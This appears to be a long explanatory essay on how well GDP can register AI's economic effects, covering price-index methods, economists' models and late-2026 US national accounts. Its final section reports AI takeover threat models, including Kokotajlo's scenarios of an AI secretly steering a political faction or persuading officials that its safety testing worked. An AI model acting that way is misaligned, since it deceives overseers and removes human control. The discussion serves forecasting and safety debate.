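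Whether the good's share of GDP shrinks depends on how buyers respond to lower prices. If the price halves each time output doubles, people spend as much on the good as before, and it keeps adding 5 points a year to GDP growth. If sellers have to cut the price by 70% to sell twice as much each year, spending on the good falls by 40% a year, and its share drops to about 0.5% in four and a half years. Information technology has largely kept its share of US GDP because people bought so much more of it as it got cheaper.

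When prices change a lot from one year to the next, measured growth also depends on which year's prices statisticians use. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), the number of apples sold rises from 10 to 20 and the number of oranges sold falls from 30 to 20, while both prices go up. Fruit output grows by 20% at the first year's prices but by only 6% at the second year's. The US accounts use the geometric mean of the two results, which gives 12.7%. Before 1996, BEA valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year, so changing the base year changed the growth rates for past years.

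### Does GDP mostly track what technology leaves alone?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks smooth GDP growth is no evidence that AI progress will be smooth. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, argues that real GDP mainly measures growth in the goods that technology has changed least. He imagines an economy that makes 3 units of apples and 3 of brass, each selling for $1. A new technique then cuts the price of brass to 10 cents and raises its output to 15 units, while nothing changes for apples. He compares growth at old and new prices, and the American formula gives a result between them:

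| Prices used | Output before | Output after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices | $6.00 | $18.00 | 200% |
| New prices | $3.30 | $4.50 | 36% |
| Geometric mean (US method) | | | 102% |

Over decades, real GDP growth measured at old prices can be vastly higher than growth measured at recent prices. Wentworth (2024), in *Some Unorthodox Ways To Achieve High GDP Growth*, supposes that the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of a trillion since 1960. At recent prices, all the transistors of 1960 were worth almost nothing, so the huge growth in their number adds little to GDP growth. Wentworth adds that at 1984 prices, GDP has grown by several orders of magnitude since 1984, almost entirely because of electronics.

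He expects the same to happen after a sudden jump in AI. Statisticians would use prices from after the jump, so the figures would mostly reflect whatever AI hadn't made cheap, such as Old Master paintings.

This conclusion is too strong for countries that chain-weight their accounts. Chain-weighting counts the growth in brass at roughly the share brass had at the time, and that growth stays in the series permanently. In the example, measured output doubles. Wentworth himself notes that the official US figures use chaining, and that a boom in one industry can then raise growth for a few years before its weight shrinks. A jump in AI would probably cause a visible burst of growth if it greatly increased the supply of things people already spent a lot on.

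In the comments on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, one reader defends the shrinking weights. The reader argues that prices reflect how much buyers value one more unit of a good, and the billionth transistor is worth far less than the thousandth. If people badly wanted more of a good, they would keep spending on it and it would keep its weight. The reader's example is wine made in 2058. Nobody can produce it at any price before that year, so its cost will then drop from infinity to a few dollars, but nobody would call this a revolution.

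Wentworth accepts the mathematics but replies that he is asking whether a smooth GDP curve is evidence of smooth technological progress, and isn't using GDP to measure what consumers gain. He seems right on that narrower point, because computing improved rapidly for decades while GDP growth stayed close to its usual rate.

### When real GDP tracks living standards

A more basic criticism applies even with perfect data and continuous chain-weighting. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, August 2026) begins with the conditions under which real GDP works well. Everyone must have the same unchanging tastes, and those tastes must be homothetic, meaning that people divide their budgets in the same proportions however rich they are. A billionaire would then spend the same share of her budget on bread as someone who was nearly starving.

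Relative prices then reflect how much everybody values a little more of one good compared with another. Growth in real consumption exactly matches growth in a consistent index of how well off people are. Having more of any good always raises the index, and the order in which goods become abundant doesn't affect the total. Leaving aside government and foreign trade, the same is true of real GDP, which Trammell treats as what people would consume if they saved nothing.

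Real people have different tastes, and they spend a smaller share of their income on food as they get richer. Recorded growth therefore depends on the order in which outputs rise. Suppose abundant food leads people to spend a larger share of their money on music, but abundant music doesn't raise the share they spend on food. A doubling of music output then adds more to real GDP growth if it comes after a doubling of food output than if it comes before. Two countries with the same initial output of every good and the same final output of every good could record different growth.

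Trammell accepts that GDP goes with prosperity in the comparisons people usually make: countries with higher GDP are nicer to live in, booms are better than recessions, and recent decades are better than earlier ones. But none of these comparisons is between two possible futures with different technologies. In that case, he thinks we should often hope for the future in which GDP has grown more slowly by 2046.

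His argument gives little reason to doubt that GDP would record a slump. The range of goods and people's tastes barely change over a few quarters, so a sharp fall in output would still show up in GDP.

### How a welcome invention can slow growth

Trammell's simplest example is an economy that produces only food, and 5% more of it every year. Somebody then invents the string quartet, and once there are more than a few performances, their number grows by 1% a year. People can get only so much enjoyment from either good in a day, so as food becomes abundant they spend more and more of their money on music. Growth is the weighted average of 5% and 1%:

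| Share of spending on string quartets | Real GDP growth |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 90% | 1.4% |
| Approaching 100% | Approaching 1% |

Everyone has as much food as before and also has music, yet growth falls towards 1%. If growth averaged 3% over the 50 years after the invention, GDP would end up at 4.4 times its starting level, compared with 11.5 times without the invention. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) show that the gap can grow without limit in a version where people divide their labour between food and music.

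Suppose the government bans string quartets after those 50 years. Music output drops to zero, which can only lower GDP further. The country then produces only food, in exactly the same amount as a country that never had music, but its real GDP is less than 40% of the other country's.

Newer goods like computer chips have grown much faster than older ones like concerts, so the assumption that the new good grows slowly may seem contrived. Trammell offers two reasons why a wider range of goods could still lower growth. First, a fixed number of researchers has to spread its effort more thinly. If they could improve productivity by 5% a year when working on one good, they might manage only 1% a year on each of five. Second, new products are expensive at first, so companies make few of them, which may slow progress where companies learn mainly by producing.

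### Every good explodes, but growth stays constant

Another of Trammell's models has an endless series of goods, and each becomes free on its own date. Productivity in making a good is 1 divided by the number of years left until that date, so it rises without limit as the date approaches. Once a good is free, people take as much as they like and spend their money on goods that are still scarce. Goods that are more than a year away from becoming free are too expensive for anyone to buy.

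Books work a bit like this. Anyone can read the *Canterbury Tales* online for free, as much as they want, so readers spend their money on new books.

In the model, the quantity people buy of each good is −ln(years left), where ln is the natural logarithm. This gives the following growth rates and weights:

| Time until the good is free | Growth in quantity (yearly rate) | Weight in spending (average good = 1) |
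|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 463% | 0.86 |
| 6 months | 289% | 1.39 |
| 3 months | 289% | 1.39 |
| 1 month | 483% | 0.83 |
| 1 day | 6,190% | 0.065 |

Apart from rounding, growth multiplied by weight is 400% in every row. The fastest-growing goods are nearly free, so people spend hardly anything on them. As one good becomes free, another takes its place, and real GDP grows at a constant 400% a year even though the output of every good eventually explodes.

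The 400% figure follows from the assumption that a good takes one year to go from unaffordable to free, and is not a forecast. If the change took a century, the same model would give growth of 4% a year.

In the model, GDP growth is constant because new goods appear at a constant pace. If AI made the whole process ten times as fast, so that goods went from unaffordable to free in ten years instead of a hundred, measured growth would rise from 4% to 40%. The model shows how GDP could hide explosive growth in each good, but GDP would still show a general acceleration of invention.

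Trammell tentatively suggests that something similar helps explain why growth in the richest countries has been so steady. He cites evidence that spending on major types of goods has typically risen as they became affordable and then fallen once people had nearly enough. Horii (2023), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, also tries to explain how GDP growth can be stable when a constant number of new goods appears each period, without exponential growth in the quantity, quality or variety of output.

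### Trammell's estimates of peak growth

Trammell's natural central case for full automation is that GDP growth would peak at between one million and ten million times today's rate, so he doesn't predict stagnation. He reasons that if robots could do everything, including build more robots, the economy could grow about as fast as they could copy themselves. To show how fast that might be, he points to octopuses, which can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and then allows for the share of output that people reinvest.

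In that case, he gives a 25% chance that growth would peak below ten times today's rate and a 25% chance that it would peak above a trillion times today's rate.

He also sees about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply permanently holds GDP back before growth has risen more than tenfold. It could be a natural resource that production needs, but it could also be something people enjoy for itself, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or human company. Adding the two possibilities gives

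1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

as the chance that growth never exceeds ten times its current rate. His median is therefore roughly 30% a year for the world economy, which is the usual threshold for explosive growth.

Some of these limits would apply only to GDP. A government could remove one by banning people from renting out beaches or working for pay. GDP would then grow faster, because the average would no longer include a slow-growing item, but people would be worse off.

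These are one economist's rough odds, and the range is so wide that hardly any evidence could contradict it. They also describe peak growth, which might come late. Trammell thinks slow adoption and internationally coordinated regulation could plausibly hold growth down for two or three decades. His estimates are therefore of little use for predicting GDP in the first years after AI became transformative.

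### Is it just Baumol's cost disease?

Growth can slow when spending shifts from industries that improve quickly, like manufacturing, to those that don't, like live music. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Readers raised it in response to an earlier post by Trammell (2025), *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*.

In that post's example, an economy growing by 2% a year automates everything and invents a second good at the same time. Growth jumps to 30% a year until people spend 66 times as much on the new good as on the old one. Output of the old good then doubles every year, while productivity in making the new one stops improving. Because the old good is only 1/67 of spending, GDP growth drops to 100% ÷ 67, or 1.5%, less than before automation.

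Jess Riedel objected that this was "still basically Baumol". In his version of the example, both goods are available from the start, but people don't want the second until they have had enough of the first. Growth slows in the same way, so the cause is people's tastes, not automation or the novelty of the second good. Riedel concluded that the past should be a reasonable guide. He expects very capable AI to raise GDP growth a lot as long as some people have unlimited wants, such as exploring other galaxies.

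Trammell readily accepted the label but thinks his version has a lesson that economists miss. They usually warn that growth could slow because some jobs still need people. In his example, machines do every job, and a new product holds down average growth. He also thinks it would be no coincidence for the new product to arrive alongside full automation, since technology that could automate all existing production would probably make new products possible too.

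He conceded that he would be surprised if new goods alone outweighed the direct boost from automation. New goods could also raise growth if their output grew faster than average. They are therefore a weak reason to expect GDP growth to stay near 2% after full automation, but a better reason to doubt that growth of, say, 6% would mean AI had changed little.

### Would another measure work better?

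Wentworth suggests valuing future output at today's prices to gauge how strange the future would look to people now. Trammell replied in the comments by imagining that somebody found a cheap way to make caviar and invented a car that ran on it. Output at today's prices might balloon, because caviar is expensive today, although life would hardly have changed.

Trammell and Jones propose a measure that doesn't depend on adding up goods at all. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which economists often estimate from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous work. The more people enjoy their lives, the more they should want to avoid a small risk of death:

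growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + rate at which people discount the future − interest rate

The last two terms account for the fact that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, the sum is 6.0% + 1% − 4.7%, or 2.3% a year. Well-being rose nearly sevenfold by this estimate, whereas it roughly doubled by conventional methods.

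The measure isn't ready to replace GDP. Under the same assumptions, it implies that well-being has fallen by 0.5% a year since 1980, which is hard to believe given how much medicine and technology have improved. If the right interest rate were four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, the measure would imply that well-being has more than halved since 1940.

Trammell thinks no single number can do everything people want from GDP. For example, he would track energy use to see how quickly people were consuming the universe's resources, and something like the value-of-life measure to see how well off they were.

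### Gaps that better data could fill

Other well-known problems with GDP would exist even if everyone had identical, homothetic tastes. Statisticians could fix or at least reduce them, and they don't all bias growth in the same direction:

| Problem | Effect on measured growth | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Services that people get free | Too low while their value is rising | Ask users how much money they would accept to give them up |
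| New products that are cheap from the start | Too low when they appear | Estimate what the first buyers would have been willing to pay |
| Quality that improves faster than price data show | Too low if buyers are final users | Track the price of a fixed level of performance |
| Home production | Too low when people start doing for themselves what they used to buy, too high when they do the opposite | Estimate the value of unpaid work |
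| Firms' unrecorded investment in new ways of working | Too low at first, too high later | Count training and reorganisation as investment |
| Huge price falls between measurements | Often too high | Collect prices and quantities more often |

Home production could matter more as AI improves. If a family does its own taxes with a free chatbot's help instead of paying an accountant $600 a year, GDP no longer includes that $600, even though the taxes still get done. *Counting AI*, a Brookings paper, recommends supplementary accounts for household time and for AI-related capital and services.

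New products can have a similar effect. One commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a pill that gave people 30 more healthy years. If the pill started expensive and slowly became cheaper, it would raise GDP a lot. If it cost almost nothing from the first day, it would add little to GDP, and hospitals' loss of business might cause a recession.

### How much are free chatbots worth?

GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits, is an attempt to add the value of new and free goods that GDP misses. In *GDP-B*, Collis, Diewert and colleagues (2025) derive the terms that GDP leaves out and estimate them for products such as Facebook and smartphone cameras, using choice experiments designed to give people a reason to answer honestly.

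Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, apply the approach to chatbots. They asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. They estimate that the average user would have wanted $98 to do so in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Multiplied by the number of users, that is $116 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. Worldwide consumer revenue from the tools was only about $14 billion in 2025.

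Most of this value comes from a minority of users. The median user would have accepted about $11 to give up chatbots in 2026, so the half who valued them least account for less than 5% of the total. The result therefore depends heavily on people who turned down large offers they knew were hypothetical. However, 12% of users refused even $500, and the estimate counts no value above that amount.

Even taken at face value, the $56 billion increase in benefits missing from GDP is less than 0.2% of US GDP. Leaving out the benefits of free chatbots could make growth look slightly too low, but the amount is too small to hide an AI-driven boom so far.

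### What happens when AI prices fall by 94% a year?

The quality of AI improves much faster than statisticians are used to. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) tracks the lowest price of AI text at fixed levels of performance and finds that it falls by about 97% a year. Because models also write longer answers than they used to, the paper puts the effective fall at 94%, so each year a dollar buys about 16 times as much AI as it did the year before. Statistical agencies treat yearly falls of 20–30% as exceptional.

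The researchers estimate that American spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, and that AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. The growth estimate treats higher test scores as equally large gains in value, which they acknowledge is uncertain. They also assumed that companies divide their computing about equally between running AI models and developing new ones.

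Most of this extra output wouldn't add to GDP directly even if statisticians accepted it, because businesses use most AI to produce something else. Suppose a law firm spends $1 million on AI and sells $10 million of advice to households. GDP includes only the $10 million, which already covers the cost of the AI. If statisticians miss an improvement in the AI, they underestimate the AI supplier's real output and overestimate the law firm's contribution by the same amount. The improvement raises measured real GDP only if legal advice becomes cheaper, better or more plentiful and the data on legal services reflect that.

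Some of the benefit already seems to be reaching official price data. Highfill and Samuels find in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* that American industries that use more AI charge lower prices, partly because they spend less on labour and materials.

Quality adjustment matters more for AI that households buy. Suppose they spend a steady 0.1% of GDP on it. If statisticians record a 25% fall in its price, AI adds about 0.03 points to growth. If they record a 16-fold improvement, the American formula gives 0.8 points with annual comparisons but only 0.3 points with quarterly ones, which is close to what continuous measurement would give. When prices fall this fast, annual comparisons could overstate growth even while poor quality adjustment understated it.

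Similar mistakes have lasted for years. Korinek and McKelvey cite an estimate that the official telephone price index rose 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because statisticians were slow to include mobile phones.

### The productivity J-curve

A new technology can also lower measured productivity before raising it. Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors named this pattern the productivity J-curve in 2021, because a graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs. Companies have to train staff and redesign their work before they benefit from the technology. The national accounts count software and research as investment, but not most of this training and redesign.

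Take a company that sells $100 million of services a year. For two years, a tenth of its staff stop serving customers and work out how to use AI, and in the third year everyone returns to normal work:

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services sold | $100m | $90m | $90m | $110m |
| New ways of working, not recorded | $0 | $10m | $10m | $0 |
| **Everything the company produced** | **$100m** | **$100m** | **$100m** | **$110m** |

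Recorded output falls by 10% and then jumps by 22% in the third year, although the company's actual output never fell and finally grew by 10%. Recorded growth is therefore too low at first and too high afterwards. Reorganisation is hard to add to the accounts because companies rarely sell it, so it has no market price. During the first two years, the company's figures look the same as if AI had made its staff less productive.

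## What do the national accounts show in late 2026?

The American economy grew at an annualised rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026. *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), a post on Econbrowser, a blog by two academic economists, gives the average since 1947 as 3.1%. But the economy grew by only about 2.3% over the four quarters to September, because it barely grew at the end of 2025 and grew at a little over 2% in the first half of 2026.

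The long-run average includes decades when the workforce grew quickly. Employment has hardly changed over the past year, so output per worker rose by a little over 2%, as GDP did. American income per person has grown at about that rate for 150 years, so by that standard the year was ordinary, even though companies spent enormous sums on AI.

### The third quarter and its revision

BEA's first estimate, published in October, put third-quarter growth at 3.4%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment rose at a 12.7% rate, the fastest since 2020. Investment rose by 37.4% in computers and related equipment and by 9.6% in software. Consumer spending grew by 3.8%, and housing investment fell by 3.3%.

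Four weeks later, BEA raised its estimate to 4.3%, mainly because of higher figures for investment and consumer spending. The income side of the accounts supports the higher number, since total income grew at a 4.4% rate after inflation.

President Trump called for an investigation and alleged that the revision was deliberate, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026). But the estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2026 has moved just as far, from 1.6% to 2.5% by October. BEA had raised it to 2.1% in June, mostly because it cut its estimate of import growth from 21.1% to 11.8% (ABA Banking Journal, 2026). The third-quarter figure may change again on 23 December, when BEA's next estimate is due.

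Growth has probably slowed since September. Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, cites the Atlanta Fed's running estimate of 2.9% growth for the fourth quarter. Brown notes that inflation-adjusted consumer spending did not grow in October, and BEA's first figures showed no growth in September either.

### Subtracting the imports

BEA also publishes how many percentage points each kind of spending added to growth. For the first estimate of 3.4%, the contributions were:

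| | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Consumer spending | +2.5 |
| Inventories (goods that firms haven't sold yet) | +1.6 |
| Other investment and government purchases | +2.6 |
| Exports minus imports | −3.3 |
| **GDP growth** | **3.4** |

The consumption and trade figures come from *U.S. economy races ahead with 3.4% growth in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), and the inventory figure comes from *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The third row is the remainder. Trade subtracted so much from growth because imports grew at a 19.7% rate while exports fell by 5.4%.

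A lot of those imports were for AI. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) quotes analysts at the firm Euler, who calculate that imported AI equipment took about 1.5 points off third-quarter growth. Semiconductors, computers, components and telecoms equipment made up 28% of all American imports. Some companies were buying early to avoid a 15% tariff due to start on 4 December.

Subtracting imported equipment when calculating GDP only cancels the investment or inventories recorded for the same equipment, so it does not support Kommersant's conclusion that AI investment is holding back American growth.

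Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the revised third-quarter figures, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted. BEA revised both upwards, which isn't surprising because it estimates spending on this equipment mainly from import data.

This comparison is approximate. It subtracts slightly too much, because some imported chips go into cars and phones. It also leaves out data centre construction, which employs American builders, although including construction up to the end of 2025 wouldn't change the overall result.

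BEA's contribution series show a similar gap over a longer period. Business investment in information-processing equipment, including imported equipment, added 0.37 percentage points to growth in 2025, up from 0.09 in 2024, according to FRED's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product*. Another BEA series, for final sales of computers, subtracts imported ones. It contributed 0.35, −0.31, −0.09 and 0.37 points in the four quarters to June 2026, an average of 0.08, according to FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*.

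The net series fluctuates partly because of timing. An imported server lowers the net figure when it arrives and raises it when someone buys the server, which may be in the next quarter, so a single quarter's figure means little. In mid-2025, the net contribution was about as large as the gross one.

Tariffs haven't led companies to switch to American equipment. Monroe (2026), in *AI-related inputs drove U.S. businesses’ import growth in 2025*, finds that AI-related goods accounted for most of the recent growth in businesses' imported inputs, and that changing tariffs had not altered where businesses bought them. As long as that is true, imports will probably keep offsetting most of the equipment spending in GDP.

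### What AI investment crowds out

Even the part of AI investment that stays in the country isn't all extra output. If electricians stop building flats to work on a data centre, data centre investment rises and housing investment falls, with little change in GDP. This is more likely when unemployment is low, as it is now. In a deep recession, the electricians might otherwise have been unemployed, in which case their work would add to output.

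Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is already displacing other investment. Construction of business premises other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025. Spending on other kinds of equipment has barely risen in two years, and housing construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Firms in several parts of the country say they can't find enough construction workers.

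AI may also crowd out housing investment by raising interest rates. Companies borrow to build data centres, and the Federal Reserve keeps rates higher because the boom adds to demand. Mortgage rates have risen by more than a percentage point in a year, to 7.32% in late October.

It is hard to say how much of the housing slump AI has caused. Rainey writes that data centres squeezed out home building, but other explanations fit too, such as the deportation of some construction workers. Baker doubts the common view that AI spending explains most of the rise in long-term interest rates, since investors may expect the Fed to keep rates high for other reasons.

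### Why more expensive computers matter

Computer prices fell for decades, but Baker reports that they rose at a 13.1% annual rate in the third quarter because AI companies want more chips than manufacturers can supply. When prices rise by 13.1%, a company that spends the same as last year gets almost 12% less computing, so its real investment falls. If prices fell by 10% instead, the same budget would buy 11% more.

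Real investment in computers still grew at a 37.4% rate. If the price figure covers the same equipment, dollar spending grew by about 55%, and about a third of that increase came from higher prices. Reports of record AI spending therefore exaggerate how fast companies are adding computing power.

The effect on real GDP is smaller because higher recorded prices also reduce the real value of imports. If statisticians overlook an improvement in imported chips and record too large a price rise, they will understate both real investment and real imports, and the two errors will roughly cancel. Mistakes about software prices affect real GDP more because American companies write much of the software they sell at home.

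Higher prices also add to spending on computers, which is now growing much faster than the rest of the economy. This is raising the weight of computers in real GDP growth, so further growth in computer investment will add more percentage points than before, and computer imports will subtract more.

### Why estimates of AI's share of growth differ

Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, attributes around a third of American growth to AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026). That would be about 0.7 percentage points a year. The article, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, credits technology companies' spending, data-centre construction, and share price gains that encourage people to spend.

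Share prices could account for that much by themselves. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) cites two researchers, Bigot and Espic, who attribute about half of the 2% growth in consumer spending in 2025 to stock market gains. Consumption is about 70% of GDP, so this comes to roughly 0.7 percentage points of GDP growth. GDP grew by 2.1% that year, according to the April BEA figures in ABA Banking Journal's *ABA DataBank* (2026). But not all of the gains were in AI companies, and shareholders spend some of their money on imports.

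Using the Fed's model, Furman estimates a smaller effect, with the buildout and share prices together raising GDP by 0.6% and lowering unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. If the 0.6% had built up evenly over two years, AI would have added 0.3 points a year, or about an eighth of recent growth.

| Estimate | What it includes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, in Kommersant | Imports of AI equipment only | −1.5 points in the third quarter |
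| Econbrowser | Computer and software investment, minus imported computers and chips | About zero in the third quarter |
| Furman | Data centres and share prices, with higher interest rates holding back other spending | GDP 0.6% higher in total |
| Oxford Economics, in PYMNTS | Technology spending, construction and share prices | About a third of growth |

Furman's is the most useful of these for judging what would have happened without AI, because it lets the rest of the economy adjust. The JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli makes the same point in the PYMNTS article: "You can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged." Furman's result still depends on his assumption about how the Fed would have behaved.

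None of these estimates suggests that AI is the only thing keeping the economy growing. University of Hawaii economists also conclude that the U.S. would not be in recession without AI (UH News, *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom*, 2026).

AI investment also adds to GDP growth only while it is increasing. If companies spent $700 billion this year and $700 billion next year, that spending would contribute nothing to next year's growth. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists wrote in October that "we are passing the peak impulse from the AI boom". GDP growth could therefore slow next year even if AI investment stayed at a record level and the technology kept improving.

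### Has using AI made the economy more productive?

Building AI and using it affect GDP in different ways. Data centres count as investment when companies build them, even if nobody ever finds a use for the computing. The benefits of using AI should appear as more output per hour of work, possibly years later and in industries that own no data centres. A country could also get these benefits by renting foreign AI without building any data centres itself.

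There is much less evidence of the second effect. Four Federal Reserve economists review the evidence up to about June in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that AI's effect on total productivity growth appears small so far. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but most of the increase came before generative AI spread, so they think other factors probably explain it.

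They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. AI's effects have been easier to see in prices. The boom has made memory chips more expensive, and software prices have also risen, enough together to raise overall inflation. They still expect AI to have large and lasting effects on productivity, with most of the transition yet to come.

The timing is good evidence that AI didn't start the productivity pickup, but weaker evidence that AI isn't helping now. If the original cause had faded and AI had taken its place, productivity growth would look the same. The review also came too early to cover the summer, when the firms using AI most heavily sharply increased their spending on it.

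Some studies of firms and industries find clearer gains. Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, estimate AI's effect indirectly because the national accounts have no line for it. In their main model, AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs that industries need, but this result is less robust in an alternative model.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed executives at American firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (2026). The executives said that AI had made their companies more productive, and they expected bigger gains to come. The measured gains were smaller than the executives perceived, and seem to come from new products and higher demand more than from cost cutting. If so, studies that measure only labour savings could miss much of the benefit. But a firm that wins customers from its rivals looks more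 productive even if the economy as a whole gains nothing.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Workers' reported time savings imply a productivity gain of 0.8–1.2%, or only 0.2–0.3 points a year over the three and a half years between ChatGPT's release and mid-2026. The total gain would be worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but it would be very hard to detect because productivity growth varies by more than 0.2–0.3 points for other reasons.

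Furman sees possible signs of a small gain in the data but calls them debatable. Before the upward revision to GDP, Baker expected third-quarter productivity growth of slightly above 2%, well below the pace of the 1990s technology boom. The J-curve could also be making productivity look weak now, but this effect has not yet been measured.

### Countries that sell the chips

The equipment that drops out of American GDP counts in the GDP of the countries that make it. A chip made in Taiwan raises Taiwan's output and exports, whether or not its American buyer earns anything from it. Growth in Taiwan is therefore a reasonable guide to how fast companies are building data centres, but it doesn't show whether AI makes its users more productive.

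One country's imports are another's exports, so all the equipment counts toward world GDP. World growth still hasn't sped up, and the IMF expects it to be lower in 2026 than in 2025.

The AI boom may still have added to growth. The projected American buildout costs about $1.3 trillion a year, or roughly 1% of world output. If such spending had grown from nothing over three years, it would have added about a third of a percentage point a year to world growth, before subtracting any other spending it crowded out. The war with Iran and expensive energy could easily reduce growth by more than that.

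### How large an effect could the figures hide?

The US national accounts show no demand slump of the kind Citrini Research imagined, at least through September. Household spending and private investment, excluding inventories, grew at a 5.8% rate in the third quarter. The first estimate, 4.9%, was already the strongest in five years. Two flat months of consumer spending are worth watching, but such pauses often happen without a recession.

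The figures also rule out explosive growth, at least in anything real GDP measures, but not smaller effects that would still matter a great deal. For example, AI could be adding half a point a year to productivity growth while something else, such as higher energy costs, takes half a point away. One more quarter of data wouldn't settle this, since BEA's estimate for a single quarter can change by 0.9 points.

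The national accounts also cannot rule out a shift of income from workers to owners, and there are some signs of one. Baker reports that total wages rose by 4.2% over the past year, or 0.6% after inflation, while real GDP grew by about 2.3%. He thinks shareholders' gains explain much of the growth in consumer spending, because wages have grown too slowly to support it.

Corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and $206 billion in the third, both at annual rates. That is a rise of $590 billion in six months, compared with roughly $700 billion in a year for the wages and benefits of the entire American workforce. Profits often jump for reasons unrelated to automation, and two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but the early figures would look like this if AI were moving income from wages to profits.

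## Would GDP give warning before the decisive events?

World growth has been ordinary in 2026, and AI researchers disagree about whether that is reassuring. Some think AI will visibly speed up the world economy years before people could lose control of AI. Others think GDP could look much as it does now until it is too late to act.

### Christiano's case for early growth

The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and to double over eight years before it first doubles in two (quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*). Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the current rate. Christiano calls this a "slow" takeoff compared with a jump straight from ordinary growth to something far faster.

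He argues that weaker versions of a technology are easier to build, so somebody builds them first, and that AI slightly weaker than the most powerful kind would still be enormously valuable. If a company could train an AI that doubled world output in a year, a rival could have made a fortune a few months earlier with one that raised output by 50%.

Christiano also thinks sudden leaps mostly happen in fields where few people have invested much. A big laboratory could leap ahead in the board game Go because its competitors were small teams, but it would struggle to leap ahead of an industry that had already spent trillions of dollars. He accepts that nuclear weapons are a major exception to his general argument.

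### Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, expects growth to stay close to normal until AI is powerful enough to do so. He thinks a small improvement in a technology can greatly change what it does.

His example is a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average but grows if each releases 1.001. After 10,000 rounds, a million neutrons become about 45 in the first case and 22 billion in the second. AI that improves its own design might cross a similar threshold.

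The comparison with a nuclear reaction shows that such thresholds exist, but the speed of a reaction also depends on how long each round takes. If a round of AI research took a month and made AI 0.1% better at research, the gain would be about 1.2% a year. Crossing a threshold would therefore cause a sudden takeoff only if the rounds were short or the improvements were large.

Yudkowsky also points to chimpanzees, whose brains are built much like ours but who can't do a tenth of what it takes to reach the Moon. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for engineering ability, whereas AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can. Yudkowsky thinks the comparison still shows that a small change in design can bring new abilities in many fields at once.

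Yudkowsky also doubts that useful AI would add much to GDP. Scientists can already design a vaccine in about a day, and most of the delay comes from testing and approval, so designing one in an hour would hardly help. Planning rules would similarly stop AI from building many more houses. He thinks an AI that could get around such barriers could probably also overpower governments. Christiano replies that AI could still greatly increase the output of factories, solar panels and robots, and that some countries would allow this.

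### Losing control before growth speeds up

Kokotajlo reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a sudden jump in AI ability. He points out that faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of AI, but they might require different abilities and take different amounts of time to follow once AI has those abilities. There is no particular reason to expect them to happen at the same time.

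GDP might not give warning, partly because AI could shape decisive events while it is still too expensive for most ordinary work. An AI that secretly guided a political faction could be worth running at $1 million a day, but an AI accountant would not be worth that price. Running the political AI for a year would cost about 0.001% of US GDP, too little to stand out in GDP figures.

In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, the AI might not need to seize anything, only to convince officials that its safety testing worked and that the people asking for more safeguards are paranoid. That could be much easier than reorganising the world economy. People might also lose control without any AI plotting against them, for example if AI-written propaganda made it much harder to agree on what was true.

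His historical precedent is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. This shows that power can shift long before growth does. The precedent is weaker evidence that people would have no warning, because the conquests took centuries and many of the people facing them could see the ships and forts.

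Christiano still expects growth to speed up before the decisive events. According to a later comment by Kokotajlo on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Christiano replied that AI products will take so little time to develop that companies can use each one widely before a much better one exists.

The answer therefore depends largely on how quickly firms can install AI. METR's November figures imply that the length of software tasks AI can do grows about tenfold in a year. A firm that took a year to reorganise around a model would end up with one far behind the best, while a firm that took a month would stay close to the best. Most firms currently seem closer to taking a year.

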